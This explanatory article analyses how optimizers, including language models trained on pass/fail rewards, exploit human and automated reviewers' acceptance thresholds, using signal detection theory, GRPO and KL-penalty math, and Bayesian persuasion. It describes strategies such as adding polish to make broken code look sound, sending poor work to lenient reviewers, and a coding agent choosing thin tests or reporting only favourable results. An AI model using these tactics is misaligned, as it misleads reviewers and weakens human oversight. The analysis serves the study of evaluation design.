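# How optimizers target the acceptance threshold of a human evaluator

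## What is an acceptance threshold, and what does it mean to target one?

An acceptance threshold is the lowest apparent quality at which an evaluator accepts a piece of work. For example, a software engineer might have ten minutes to review a code change that a language model wrote. The engineer reads the description, skims the changed lines, perhaps checks whether the automated tests passed, and approves or rejects the change. The change's true quality depends on whether it does its job and whether it breaks something later, but the engineer's decision depends only on its apparent quality, which is how good it looks after ten minutes.

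Most code review tools offer only those two answers by default. In *Code Review as Decision-Making*, Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025) watched ten developers work through 34 reviews in a tool that lets each reviewer vote from −2 to +2. A change still needs a total of +2 before it can be merged into the main code, so the final outcome is still pass or fail.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software firm from January 2024 to April 2026, as the share of code changes that the firm labelled as AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90%. The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, which roughly doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of changes with at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about 50%. The code didn't necessarily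 get worse. The share of changes that undid earlier ones declined slightly, and although that measure misses many kinds of defect, it would probably have risen if quality had suddenly collapsed.

Anyone who submits work to such a reviewer and gains from each approval has a reason to find out what passes. An optimizer is any process that changes outputs so that more of them pass, such as a training algorithm, a trained model, or a person with an incentive. It doesn't need intentions, since a training algorithm that strengthens whatever behaviour preceded an approval will move outputs toward what reviewers approve even if nobody planned it. An optimizer targets a threshold when it shapes outputs, or chooses where to send them, according to what will get them approved, and true quality matters only as far as it helps with that.

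### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard account of decisions like the reviewer's, in which an observer picks one of two answers on noisy evidence. It began with experiments on perception, such as judging which of two small weights is heavier. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) lists eyewitness identification and medical diagnosis among its later uses. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) also lists personnel selection and industrial inspection, which closely resemble code review.

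Suppose that every code change is either good or bad, and that the reviewer's impression of it is a single number, its apparent quality. Good changes look better on average, but a good change can have a clumsy description, a bad one can look tidy, and the same reviewer might form a different impression on another day. The impressions therefore form two overlapping bell curves, with the one for good changes further to the right. The reviewer picks a point on the scale and accepts everything at or above it. This point is the acceptance threshold, which signal detection theory calls the criterion. No position is correct in itself. Wixted points out that the observer sets the criterion, influenced by instructions, incentives and the trade-off between speed and accuracy.

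Two numbers describe the result. The correct acceptance rate (psychologists say "hit rate") is the share of good outputs that the evaluator accepts. The false acceptance rate (the "false alarm rate") is the share of bad outputs that the evaluator accepts. Its denominator is all bad outputs, not all accepted outputs, so a reviewer who accepts 16% of bad changes may approve almost no bad code in a month when people submit very little of it.

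In the theory, sensitivity is the distance between the means of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It is written d' (pronounced "d-prime") and does not depend on where the criterion sits. When d' = 0, the curves coincide and the evaluator cannot tell good from bad.

For a worked example, let bad changes have a mean apparent quality of 0 and good changes a mean of 2, with normal distributions and a standard deviation of 1 for both, so that d' = 2. Write k for the criterion and Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Then:

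correct acceptance rate = Φ(2 − k)
false acceptance rate = Φ(−k)

A reviewer who sets the criterion midway between the means, at k = 1, accepts Φ(1) = 84% of the good changes and Φ(−1) = 16% of the bad ones. At k = 0.5, a case that Stanislaw and Todorov also use, the rates are Φ(1.5) = 93% and Φ(−0.5) = 31%. Both reviewers tell good code from bad equally well, but the second requires less before accepting a change. The lower criterion lets in nine more of every hundred good changes and fifteen more of every hundred bad ones. Whether that trade is sensible depends on how common bad changes are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

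We can also calculate the sensitivity d' from the two acceptance rates. If z is the inverse of Φ, then d' = z(correct acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate). This gives 1 − (−1) = 2 for the reviewer at k = 1 and 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 for the reviewer at k = 0.5, so the two reviewers have the same sensitivity even though their acceptance rates are quite different.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the correct acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate for every possible position of the criterion. It runs from the corner where the evaluator rejects everything to the corner where the evaluator accepts everything. Higher sensitivity bends the curve closer to the corner where the evaluator accepts all good work and no bad work. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen good output looks better than a randomly chosen bad one, about 92%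 when d' = 2. An evaluator who becomes stricter or more lenient moves along the same curve, which changes only when apparent quality becomes better or worse at separating good work from bad.

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer's criterion or the quality of the submissions has changed. Suppose half of all submitted changes are good, so the reviewer at k = 1 approves 50% of everything. If approvals climb to 62%, the reviewer may have lowered the criterion to 0.5, or the criterion may have stayed the same while the share of good changes rose from 50% to 68%. Both explanations fit the approval rate equally well. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that 400 repeat reviewers of AI-written code went from approving 30.1% of it to approving 36.8%. The study had no direct measure of the code's quality, so this increase is ambiguous in the same way.

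The arithmetic above assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that equal width is often doubtful, and that without it d' can change with the criterion even when the overlap between the curves stays the same. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, fitted signal detection theory to three small language models and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions tested. The evidence was the probability that each model assigned to its own answers to factual questions. That task differs from grading someone else's code, but the result is still a reason to prefer the area under the ROC curve, which needs no assumption about widths, when the evaluator is a model.

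### Three ways to exploit a threshold

An optimizer can exploit an acceptance threshold by doing only enough to meet it, by misleading the evaluator, or by targeting lenient evaluators. One optimizer may do all three at once, but each does different damage and leaves different traces in the data.

*Stopping at the threshold* means producing work only good enough to pass. For example, an optimizer might fix a reported bug but leave an identical one two lines below because nobody will check there. The evaluator is not wrong to accept such work if the threshold is where the evaluator wanted it, but loses the better work that the optimizer could have produced. Detecting this loss requires a measure of true quality finer than pass or fail, such as the judgment of an expert who spends a day on each change that the reviewer checked in ten minutes. On that measure, many outputs will be just above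 the threshold and few far above it. The optimizer aims slightly above the threshold because impressions are noisy, and work whose expected apparent quality is exactly at the threshold fails half the time. The false acceptance rate need not change. Clustering just above the threshold could also mean that the optimizer is doing its best and can barely reach the standard, so a more informative test is to move the threshold and see whether the cluster moves with it.

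*Misleading the evaluator* means raising apparent quality without raising true quality. For example, the model adds a confident summary and comments in the house style, which make a broken change look sound. In signal detection theory, the curve for bad work shifts to the right while the criterion stays the same. If bad changes in the worked example look one standard deviation better than before, sensitivity drops from 2 to 1, and the reviewer at k = 1 accepts 50% of bad changes, up from 16%. The correct acceptance rate stays at 84%.

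A rising false acceptance rate can mean that the reviewer is being misled, but it can also mean that the reviewer has become more lenient. The correct acceptance rate helps show which, because it also rises when the criterion drops, but doesn't change in the example above. A more direct check is to slip some old changes of known quality back into the reviewer's queue. If the reviewer accepts the same share of the old bad changes as before, the reviewer hasn't changed and the new bad changes have become harder to recognize.

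*Targeting lenient evaluators* means directing poor work at the people, models or tests most likely to accept it. More bad work can then get through even if it looks no better and no evaluator changes. For example, if two reviewers each have d' = 2, a strict one (k = 1.5) accepts 7% of bad changes and a lenient one (k = 0.5) accepts 31%. Assigning bad changes to the two at random lets 19% through overall, and sending them all to the lenient reviewer raises that to 31%. Choosing an evaluator is also a detection problem, because whoever chooses must tell lenient evaluators from strict ones. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley models a scammer who scores potential victims on how promising they look and approaches only those above a cut-off. An ROC curve describes how well the scammer can choose, just as it describes how well an evaluator can tell good work from bad.

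The evidence for this kind of targeting is a concentration of bad work on some evaluators, which is visible only in records that identify who judged what. Pooled figures can mislead. In the example, if the good changes are still split equally between the two reviewers but the bad changes all go to the lenient one, the d' calculated from their combined decisions falls from about 1.8 to 1.4. That looks as though a reviewer has become easier to fool, although neither has. A relevant check comes from He and colleagues, who compared changes at their company by the same author, in the same month and of similar size. Those labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as the rest to get a human review, so there is no sign that AI-authored work went without human review altogether, but the comparison doesn't show whether it went to the more lenient reviewers.

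Each of these tests needs a measure of true quality that does not come from the evaluator being studied. Such measures are expensive, which is usually why the evaluator was given only ten minutes.

### Which training signals contain a threshold?

Approval is one of several kinds of judgment that shape a language model. The two training methods that matter most here both use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more. They differ in where the reward comes from, and only one of them has a pass mark.

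Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps, of which producing that starting model is the first. Next, people compare answers to the same question and say which they prefer, and developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

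P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 points to 95%.

This formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves each probability unchanged. The comparisons therefore fix no zero point and no level at which an answer becomes acceptable. Lambert explains that the preferred answer is only better than the alternative on offer, and both may be wrong. During the last step, a higher score always earns a higher reward, however high the score already is. Pairwise preference training therefore has no threshold at which an optimizer would stop. Over-optimization, nearly the opposite of stopping at a threshold, is what tends to go wrong. The reward model only approximates what people want, so training can keep raising the score after the answers stop improving.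 Lambert says that the method therefore needs regularization, meaning limits on how strongly training optimizes the score.

Training on a pass/fail reward replaces the reward model with a check. The language model attempts a task, and a program called a verifier awards 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it does not. Two examples that *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives are running unit tests (small automatic checks of what a piece of code does) and comparing a multiple-choice answer with the key. Developers usually call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) its best-known successes are in mathematics and code, where the check is nearly unambiguous. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares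 each attempt with the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to produce that attempt again, and a negative one makes it less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing attempt about −0.6. In practice, the formula also has a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero.

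The threshold here is sharp. The two passing attempts get the same advantage, +1.7, even if one is a careful repair and the other an ugly patch that barely passed. Once all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from the task. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that this happens in the training of coding agents even when the passing attempts differ a great deal in how well the model debugged. The reward doesn't push the model to improve a passing solution. That isn't evidence that models stop at the threshold, since the habits that make a solution pass may also make it good.

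A threshold in a computer program can also produce false acceptances. Fatigue doesn't affect a unit test, but the test covers only the behaviour its writer thought to check. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. If a wrong solution earns a reward of 1, training makes it more common.

Tasks with checkable answers can be rewarded without a pass/fail threshold. *Small Search Agents* compares three reward designs for a question-answering model with under a billion parameters. Rewarding exact matches with the reference answer did worst in all three training runs, even when success was measured by exact matches. The gains came from a reward that gave partial credit for overlapping words. Human feedback can contain a threshold if the developer asks for a verdict on a single answer. Many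 applications do this with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Pressing one is an approve/reject decision much like the code reviewer's, though the criterion may differ from user to user.

Asking an evaluator whether an answer is acceptable creates a threshold that an optimizer can stop at, while asking which of two answers is better does not. An optimizer can mislead the evaluator in either case, because a rater comparing two answers can prefer the one that merely looks better. Developers often use both methods on the same model, starting with preference training and then using pass/fail rewards. Even a model trained without a threshold faces one after deployment, when a reviewer has ten minutes to approve or reject its code change.

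## When does optimization stop at the threshold?

An optimizer has a reason to stop at a threshold when higher quality would have a drawback for it and no benefit. Either condition can fail. Some producers earn a reputation for work well above the threshold, and a language model in training usually incurs no penalty for giving a better answer. Three small models help separate the cases. In the first, a producer must spend resources on each unit of quality. The second describes a language model trained on a pass/fail reward, where better answers may carry no penalty. The third, which economists call Bayesian persuasion, fixes the quality of the work and lets the optimizer choose what evidence the evaluator sees.

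### A producer who pays for quality

Suppose a producer earns V if the evaluator accepts a piece of work, and pays k for each unit of quality q. The evaluator accepts anything at or above the threshold t. If the evaluator measures quality without error, the producer's profit is V − kq when q is at least t and −kq when it is lower. Quality above t adds cost but no revenue, and quality below t earns nothing. The best choice is therefore t if V exceeds the cost of reaching it (kt < V), and zero otherwise. With V = 10, k = 1 and t = 5, a producer who delivers quality 5 makes a profit of 5. Delivering 6 would reduce the profit to 4, and delivering 4.9 would result in a loss of 4.9.

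Real evaluators misjudge, so let apparent quality equal true quality plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The producer now passes with probability Φ((q − t)/s), with Φ as before, and the expected profit is

V Φ((q − t)/s) − kq.

To allow for the noise, the producer adds a safety margin, m = q − t. More margin is worth buying for as long as the extra chance of passing is worth more than it costs. The producer stops where the two are equal:

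(V/s) φ(m/s) = k,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With the numbers above and s = 1, the condition becomes φ(m) = 0.1, which holds at m = 1.66 and at m = −1.66. The negative solution is a low point in profit, because below the threshold each further unit of quality raises the chance of passing by more than the last one did. The producer therefore aims for a quality of 6.66, passes about 95% of the time and makes 2.9 on average.

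Solving for the margin gives

m = s √(2 ln(V / (k s √(2π)))).

The stakes enter through a logarithm under a square root, so they matter surprisingly little. A prize ten times as large raises the margin from 1.66 to 2.72, and a prize a hundred times as large raises it to 3.46. The cost of quality has the same weak effect until the producer gives up altogether:

| Cost per unit of quality | Quality chosen | Pass rate | Average profit |
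|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 99.7% | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 98% | 6.3 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 95% | 2.9 |
| 1.4 | 6.4 | 93% | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | about 0% | 0 |

The same collapse happens if the evaluator raises the threshold too far. With k = 1, the producer delivers work of quality 9.5 at a threshold of 7.8 but nothing at 7.9. The producer never aims slightly below the threshold, wherever the evaluator sets it.

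Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, analyse a fuller version in which a principal, such as a university or an employer, approves or rejects applicants based on a noisy signal of their effort. The applicants have different costs of effort. For a given approval standard, an applicant either makes no effort or aims at or above the standard, and the optimal effort satisfies the condition given earlier. Applicants with lower costs aim higher. As the noise vanishes, however, everyone who makes an effort ends up exactly at the standard, so the most able applicants look the same as those for whom effort was barely worthwhile. Effort in that model is only a signal and does not improve the applicant. The principal also adjusts the standard to the applicants' behaviour, whereas the threshold here is fixed.

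The margin depends on the payment jumping at the threshold. Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed this for legal standards in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*. In one of their examples, a railway must decide how much to spend on preventing sparks that can set fire to neighbouring fields. If the railway knows the legal standard, and the courts have set it at the socially optimal level, it complies exactly. If it is unsure where a court will draw the line, its level of care depends on how damages are calculated. Under one rule, a railway that falls just short of the standard pays for all the expected harm. To avoid that large penalty, it may take more care than is socially optimal. Under another rule, it pays only for the harm beyond what the standard allows. A small violation then costs almost nothing, and the railway takes too little care. Calfee and Craswell note that errors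 in measuring the defendant's behaviour have the same marginal effect as an uncertain standard, so their argument also applies to an evaluator with noisy impressions. Acceptance is like full damages, because the whole prize depends on which side of the threshold the work falls.

When a producer stops improving its work depends on the net cost of quality. Suppose that each unit of quality also brings the producer a benefit of 0.9 through reputation or pride, whether or not this evaluator notices. The net cost falls from 1 to 0.1, and the chosen quality rises from 6.7 to 7.7. If the benefit exceeds the cost, the producer has no reason to stop at all. An expert who produces work of quality 8 without trying also has no reason to cut it to 6.66, because doing so would save no effort.

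So far the producer could raise apparent quality only by doing better work. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) studies what happens when the producer can also game the evaluation. In its example, a student can prepare for a standardized test by learning the material, learning tricks specific to the format, or cheating. The evaluator's decision rule affects which of these the student invests in.

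The producer model can include such a choice. Suppose that polish, such as a confident summary, can add up to three units of apparent quality at a cost of 0.5 each, while true quality still costs 1 per unit. The producer adds all three units of polish, then adds true quality until apparent quality reaches 6.66, as before. True quality is now 3.66, well below the threshold of 5, but the pass rate is still 95%, so the evaluator sees nothing unusual in it. If polish were unlimited, the producer would add nothing else. Apparent quality would rise to 7.04 and the pass rate to 98%, while true quality would be zero.

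### A model trained on a pass/fail reward

A language model in training doesn't pay for quality in this way. All passing answers earn the same reward, and a better one costs the model nothing extra. Many developers do add a penalty for moving away from the base model, meaning the model as it was before this round of training. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the base model produces output y, π(y) for the trained model's probability, and R(y) for the reward. Training then tries to maximize

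Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the derivation adds a constant λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

R(y) − β [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0.

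Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training, at its optimum, takes the base model's distribution and reweights each output according to its reward.

With a pass/fail reward, every passing output gets the same factor, e^(1/β), and every failing output gets a factor of 1, so the relative frequencies of the passing outputs don't change. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the example of a base model with five possible outputs, with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, of which only the first three pass. As β approaches zero, the probabilities of those three approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and those of the other two approach zero. The second output remains 2.2 times as likely as the first. If the second is an ugly patch and the first a careful repair, training makes both more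 common but doesn't change their ratio. Dymetman calls the limit the filtered model, because it is the distribution that results from sampling from the base model and discarding every failure.

If the base model passes with probability A, the trained model's odds of passing are e^(1/β) × A/(1 − A). Dymetman calculates that the trained model reaches a 90% pass rate at β = 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time, and at β = 0.45 if it passes half the time.

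Now suppose the quality of the base model's outputs is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2. Only 2.3% of outputs pass. Training with β = 0.168 raises this to 90% and raises the mean quality of all outputs from 0 to 2.13, but the mean quality of passing outputs stays at 2.37.

Those passing outputs are close to the threshold. About 73% lie between 2 and 2.5, and only 6% lie above 3. This cluster comes entirely from the base model, which rarely produced anything much better than 2, so it isn't evidence that the model learned to do as little as possible. With the threshold at 0, passing outputs have a mean quality of 0.80 and are much less tightly clustered. When a test is hard, passing work will therefore cluster just above the pass mark even if nothing has lowered its quality.

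To lower the mean quality of passing outputs, the reward must penalize quality. For example, better answers may take longer to write, and the developer may penalize length. If the reward deducts c for each unit of quality, the reweighting formula multiplies the base model's probabilities by an additional factor of e^(−cq/β). For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, this is equivalent to moving its mean from 0 to −c/β. If the penalty moves the mean to −2, the mean quality of passing outputs falls from 2.37 to 2.23 when the threshold is 2, and from 0.80 to 0.37 when it is 0. The drop is larger at the lower threshold, which passing outputs had exceeded by more on average.

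The charge also affects how often the model passes. With β still at 0.168, c is 0.34, about a third of the reward for passing. The pass rate drops from 99.7% to 90% at the easy threshold, and from 90% to 1.2% at the hard one, where the reward for passing no longer makes up for the charge. The producer gives up for the same reason, and the two models give the same result in a limiting case. If quality has a floor at zero and β shrinks toward zero while c stays fixed, training concentrates on outputs of quality exactly t when ct is less than 1, and on outputs of quality zero when ct is more than 1. The producer without noise does the same when V = 1 and k = c.

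The reweighting result extends to GRPO, the training algorithm that compares each attempt with others at the same task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) analyses GRPO with a pass/fail reward and a KL penalty, but without the limit on the size of each update. In every round, the optimal model multiplies the base model's probabilities by one factor for passing outputs and another for failing ones. The factors change between rounds because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which depends on the current pass rate. Under mild assumptions, the pass rate settles above the base model's. The relative probabilities of the passing outputs remain the same as in the base model.

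All this assumes that training finds the optimum and that the model can represent it. Dymetman argues that real models often can't, and gives an example small enough to compute exactly. The outputs are sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence passes if its first and last symbols match. The model's choice of each symbol depends only on the one before, so it can't match the last symbol to the first directly, but it can pass by repeating the same symbol. At β = 0.2, training puts 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, whereas the filtered model would have given about half its probability to the other six passing sequences. At β = 0.1, training puts 97% on 000 alone. Dymetman presents this collapse as a tendency in larger models, without a formal guarantee. The outputs that remain are those the model can produce reliably, and they may be better or worse than the average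 passing output.

Some developers leave out the KL penalty. Dymetman points out that all distributions that always pass then get the same reward, whether they repeat one answer or keep the full variety of the base model's correct answers. Nothing in the reward preserves qualities that the check doesn't measure. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove a version of this for the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the reasoning can move arbitrarily far from human language while the expected reward never falls. The proof gives no reason to expect drift toward the text that is worst or easiest to produce. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, saw a mild case when they trained without a KL penalty and with a check that accepted answers outside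 the requested box. Their models gradually stopped using the box.

### When every attempt passes

GRPO also stops for the mechanical reason mentioned earlier, which is that the model learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical rewards, whether they all pass or all fail. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, give the probability of such a group. If each of G attempts passes with probability p, it is

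p^G + (1 − p)^G.

In a group of eight independent attempts, the chance that all eight pass is under 1% when the model passes half the time, 43% when it passes 90% of the time and 92% when it passes 99% of the time.

The average update shrinks as well. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) rewrites GRPO's objective, for 0/1 rewards, as a difference between passing and failing attempts multiplied by √(p(1 − p)). This factor is 0.5 when p is one half, 0.3 at 90% and 0.1 at 99%. Mahrooghi and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, the size of the gradient can't exceed a fixed multiple of the same factor. (The gradient is the direction and strength of the adjustment that training makes to the model.)

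Singh and colleagues give some practical evidence that the useful signal comes from tasks with mixed results. They trained mostly on problems the model had about an even chance of solving. With the same amount of generated text, this improved one small model's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and another's by 0.8.

Losing the signal is different from having a reason to stop, and the difference affects how far above the threshold a model can get. The reweighting model assumes that training can adjust the probability of each output separately. In real networks, outputs share parameters, so training that makes failures rarer may also improve the outputs that already pass. The opposite extreme is a model that can only shift its whole distribution of quality, which is normal with mean θ and standard deviation 1. With the threshold at 2, the pass rate is Φ(θ − 2). Its slope, φ(θ − 2), is always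 positive, so more quality always helps a little, as it does for a producer with k = 0.

Raising the mean soon has little effect on the pass rate. The slope falls from 0.40 at a mean of 2 to 0.054 at 4 and 0.004 at 5. With a mean of 4, about 83% of groups of eight pass in full and produce no update, and with a mean of 5 about 99% do. Training would stall about three standard deviations above the threshold because there would be too few failures to learn from. A developer could restart it by supplying harder tasks, and what the model learned from them might also improve its work on the easier ones.

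A KL penalty changes this picture, because it keeps acting after the rewards have become uniform. For the model that can only shift its mean, the penalty is βθ²/2, and the optimum satisfies

φ(θ − 2) = βθ.

The producer's condition also applies here, with distance from the base model in place of the producer's cost. With β = 0.1, mean quality settles at 2.83 and the model passes 80% of the time. With β = 0.01, mean quality settles at 4.13 and the model passes 98% of the time. A penalty that developers add to preserve the base model's abilities can also limit how far quality rises above the threshold, even though the penalty has no term for quality.

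### A prosecutor who chooses the investigation

An optimizer that can't change the quality of the work may still be able to choose the evidence about it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs on whatever evidence she sees, and she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%, her acceptance threshold.

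The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order and whom to subpoena. The judge knows which investigation he chose, and the law requires him to report the full result. Only 30% of defendants are guilty, so the judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation. With a perfect investigation, she convicts that 30%.

The best investigation for the prosecutor lies in between. It always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, so an incriminated defendant is guilty with probability exactly 50%. At that probability the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and by assumption she then convicts. (If she didn't, the prosecutor could make the evidence slightly stronger.) She therefore convicts 60% of defendants,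 even though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

The prosecutor can't do better than this. To keep the probability of guilt at 50%, the pool of convicted defendants must contain a guilty defendant for each innocent one, and there are only 30 guilty defendants. If the evidence against the convicted were stronger, the prosecutor could add more innocent defendants to the pool without losing the convictions. If the investigation cleared a guilty defendant, he could gain by incriminating that defendant too. So the judge never acquits a guilty defendant, and the probability of guilt for everyone she convicts is exactly at the 50% threshold.

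Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a geometric argument that applies to more general cases. It uses a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief in guilt. The payoff is 0 below 50% and 1 from 50% upward, so the graph is a step. An investigation replaces the judge's initial belief of 30% with several possible beliefs, whose average must still be 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that leaves the judge's belief at either 0% or 50%. The straight line joining those two points on the graph has a height of 0.6 at a belief of 30%, and this height is the conviction rate.

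The prosecutor targets the judge's threshold by choosing what information she receives. This changes neither the number of guilty defendants nor the judge's average belief. A perfect investigation would make the judge more certain of guilt than she needs to be to convict. The prosecutor instead uses that surplus evidence to get as many innocent defendants as possible convicted along with the guilty. In signal detection terms, the correct acceptance rate is 100% and the false acceptance rate is 43%.

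The prosecutor's investigation does not make the judge more accurate. If she acquits everyone without hearing any evidence, she is right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she correctly convicts 30 defendants and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right in 70 cases. A stricter standard of proof would help her. If she required a 75% probability of guilt, the prosecutor could get at most 40 convictions, 10 of them wrong.

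A coding agent that chooses its own tests is in a similar position to the prosecutor. Suppose that 30% of its changes are good and that the reviewer approves any change that is at least as likely to be good as bad. A test suite that passes every good change and 3/7 of the bad ones gets 60% of the changes approved. The agent has reported every result truthfully, and the reviewer may know that the suite is thin. Training that rewards approval could produce such a suite without anyone planning it, because thinner tests get more changes approved until the reviewer stops trusting them.

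The comparison has limits. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor commits to an investigation and can't hide or distort the results. An agent that runs many tests and reports only the favourable ones breaks that assumption, and a reviewer who doesn't realize this is being misled. The prosecutor also can't calibrate the evidence so finely without knowing the judge's threshold and the share of defendants who are guilty. Finally, few reviewers update their beliefs as accurately as the judge does.

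### What would show that a model is wrong?

In the producer model, lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 should reduce the quality of the producer's work from 6.66 to 5.66. If quality stays at 6.66, the producer wasn't stopping at the threshold. Raising the threshold should raise quality by the same amount until the producer gives up, when quality should drop to nearly zero. A gradual decline would be evidence against the model, unless the data combine many producers with different costs. The margin above the threshold should also grow slightly when the prize gets larger.

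To evaluate a model trained on a pass/fail reward, researchers can compare it with its base model. They sample many outputs from the base model, discard those that fail, and have an independent expert grade the rest. Under the reweighting model, the trained model's passing outputs should have the same distribution of quality. If they are worse, training discouraged quality, let it drift, or concentrated the model on outputs that happened to be poor. Better outputs would mean that training improved habits the check didn't directly reward.

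When the check is noisy, an output far above the threshold passes more reliably than one just above it, so it earns a higher average reward and becomes relatively more common.

Bayesian persuasion predicts that the share of accepted outputs that are good will equal the evaluator's standard of proof, and that all rejected outputs will be bad. Suppose a reviewer approves only changes with at least a 90% chance of being good, and a later audit finds that 99% of the approved changes are good. Whoever chose the tests could have gotten more changes approved, so they weren't targeting the threshold in this way. Finding many good changes among the rejected ones would also count against the model. If the reviewer becomes stricter, the model predicts more demanding tests and fewer approvals, even if the underlying work stays the same.

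### Graded and pairwise rewards

None of these stopping points applies if the evaluator pays for each unit of apparent quality. If the producer earns w per unit and spends k to produce it, errors in the evaluator's reading average out, and the expected profit from quality q is (w − k)q. Every further unit is profitable as long as w is greater than k. If each further unit costs more than the last, the producer stops when the next one would cost w. That point depends on the producer's costs and the rate of pay, not on a pass mark.

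Training on a graded reward gives a similar result. If the reward is wq, the reweighting formula turns a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 into one with mean w/β and the same standard deviation, so outputs don't gather at any particular level. The developer can raise the mean further by reducing β. In practice, the over-optimization that Lambert describes limits how far this improves true quality. A graded score can also contain a threshold at the top, because an output that already gets a ten out of ten can't score any higher.

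The prosecutor's advantage would also disappear if the judge set a sentence in proportion to the probability of guilt. The average sentence would then be 30% of the maximum under any investigation, because the judge's beliefs always average 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that the prosecutor can gain only if the judge's response is not linear in her beliefs. They find that revealing everything is optimal when the prosecutor's payoff curves upward as the judge's belief in guilt rises, and that revealing nothing is optimal when it curves downward.

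With pairwise comparison, the answer depends on what the optimizer is rewarded for. In standard RLHF, the reward is the reward model's score, so the argument about graded rewards applies. If the reward is for the win itself, a fixed rival is effectively a noisy threshold. Suppose that a producer receives 10 for beating a rival whose quality is fixed at 5, that the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of winning, and that each unit of quality subtracts 1 from the producer's total reward, win or lose. The producer would aim 2.06 above the rival and win 89% of the time.

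That threshold moves if the rival improves too. When two such producers are equally good, extra quality raises either one's chance of winning at a rate of 25 percentage points per unit, which is worth 2.5 and costs 1. Each therefore has a reason to pull ahead, whatever level they have both reached. Once both deliver quality 5, each spends as much as it wins on average, and one of them may drop out.

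## Do people bunch at thresholds that other people set?

People do bunch at thresholds, often because someone pushed near misses over the line rather than because good producers stopped there. Bunching is an excess of outcomes just on the passing side of a threshold, usually with a shortage just below it. Producers may cause it by producing only enough quality to pass, but other causes are possible. Evaluators may discard near misses, people may honestly work harder when they are close, or rounding may cluster results at particular values. The best-measured human cases are exam scores, school accountability and published statistics, and recent experiments give language models the same opportunities as human researchers.

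### Exam graders in New York

New York's Regents Examinations are high school exit exams scored from 0 to 100. Students needed at least 65 in each of five core subjects for a Regents diploma, while 55 was enough for a lower diploma that the state gradually withdrew. Until 2012, teachers at the student's own school graded the exams. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues analysed 1.6 million core exams taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010.

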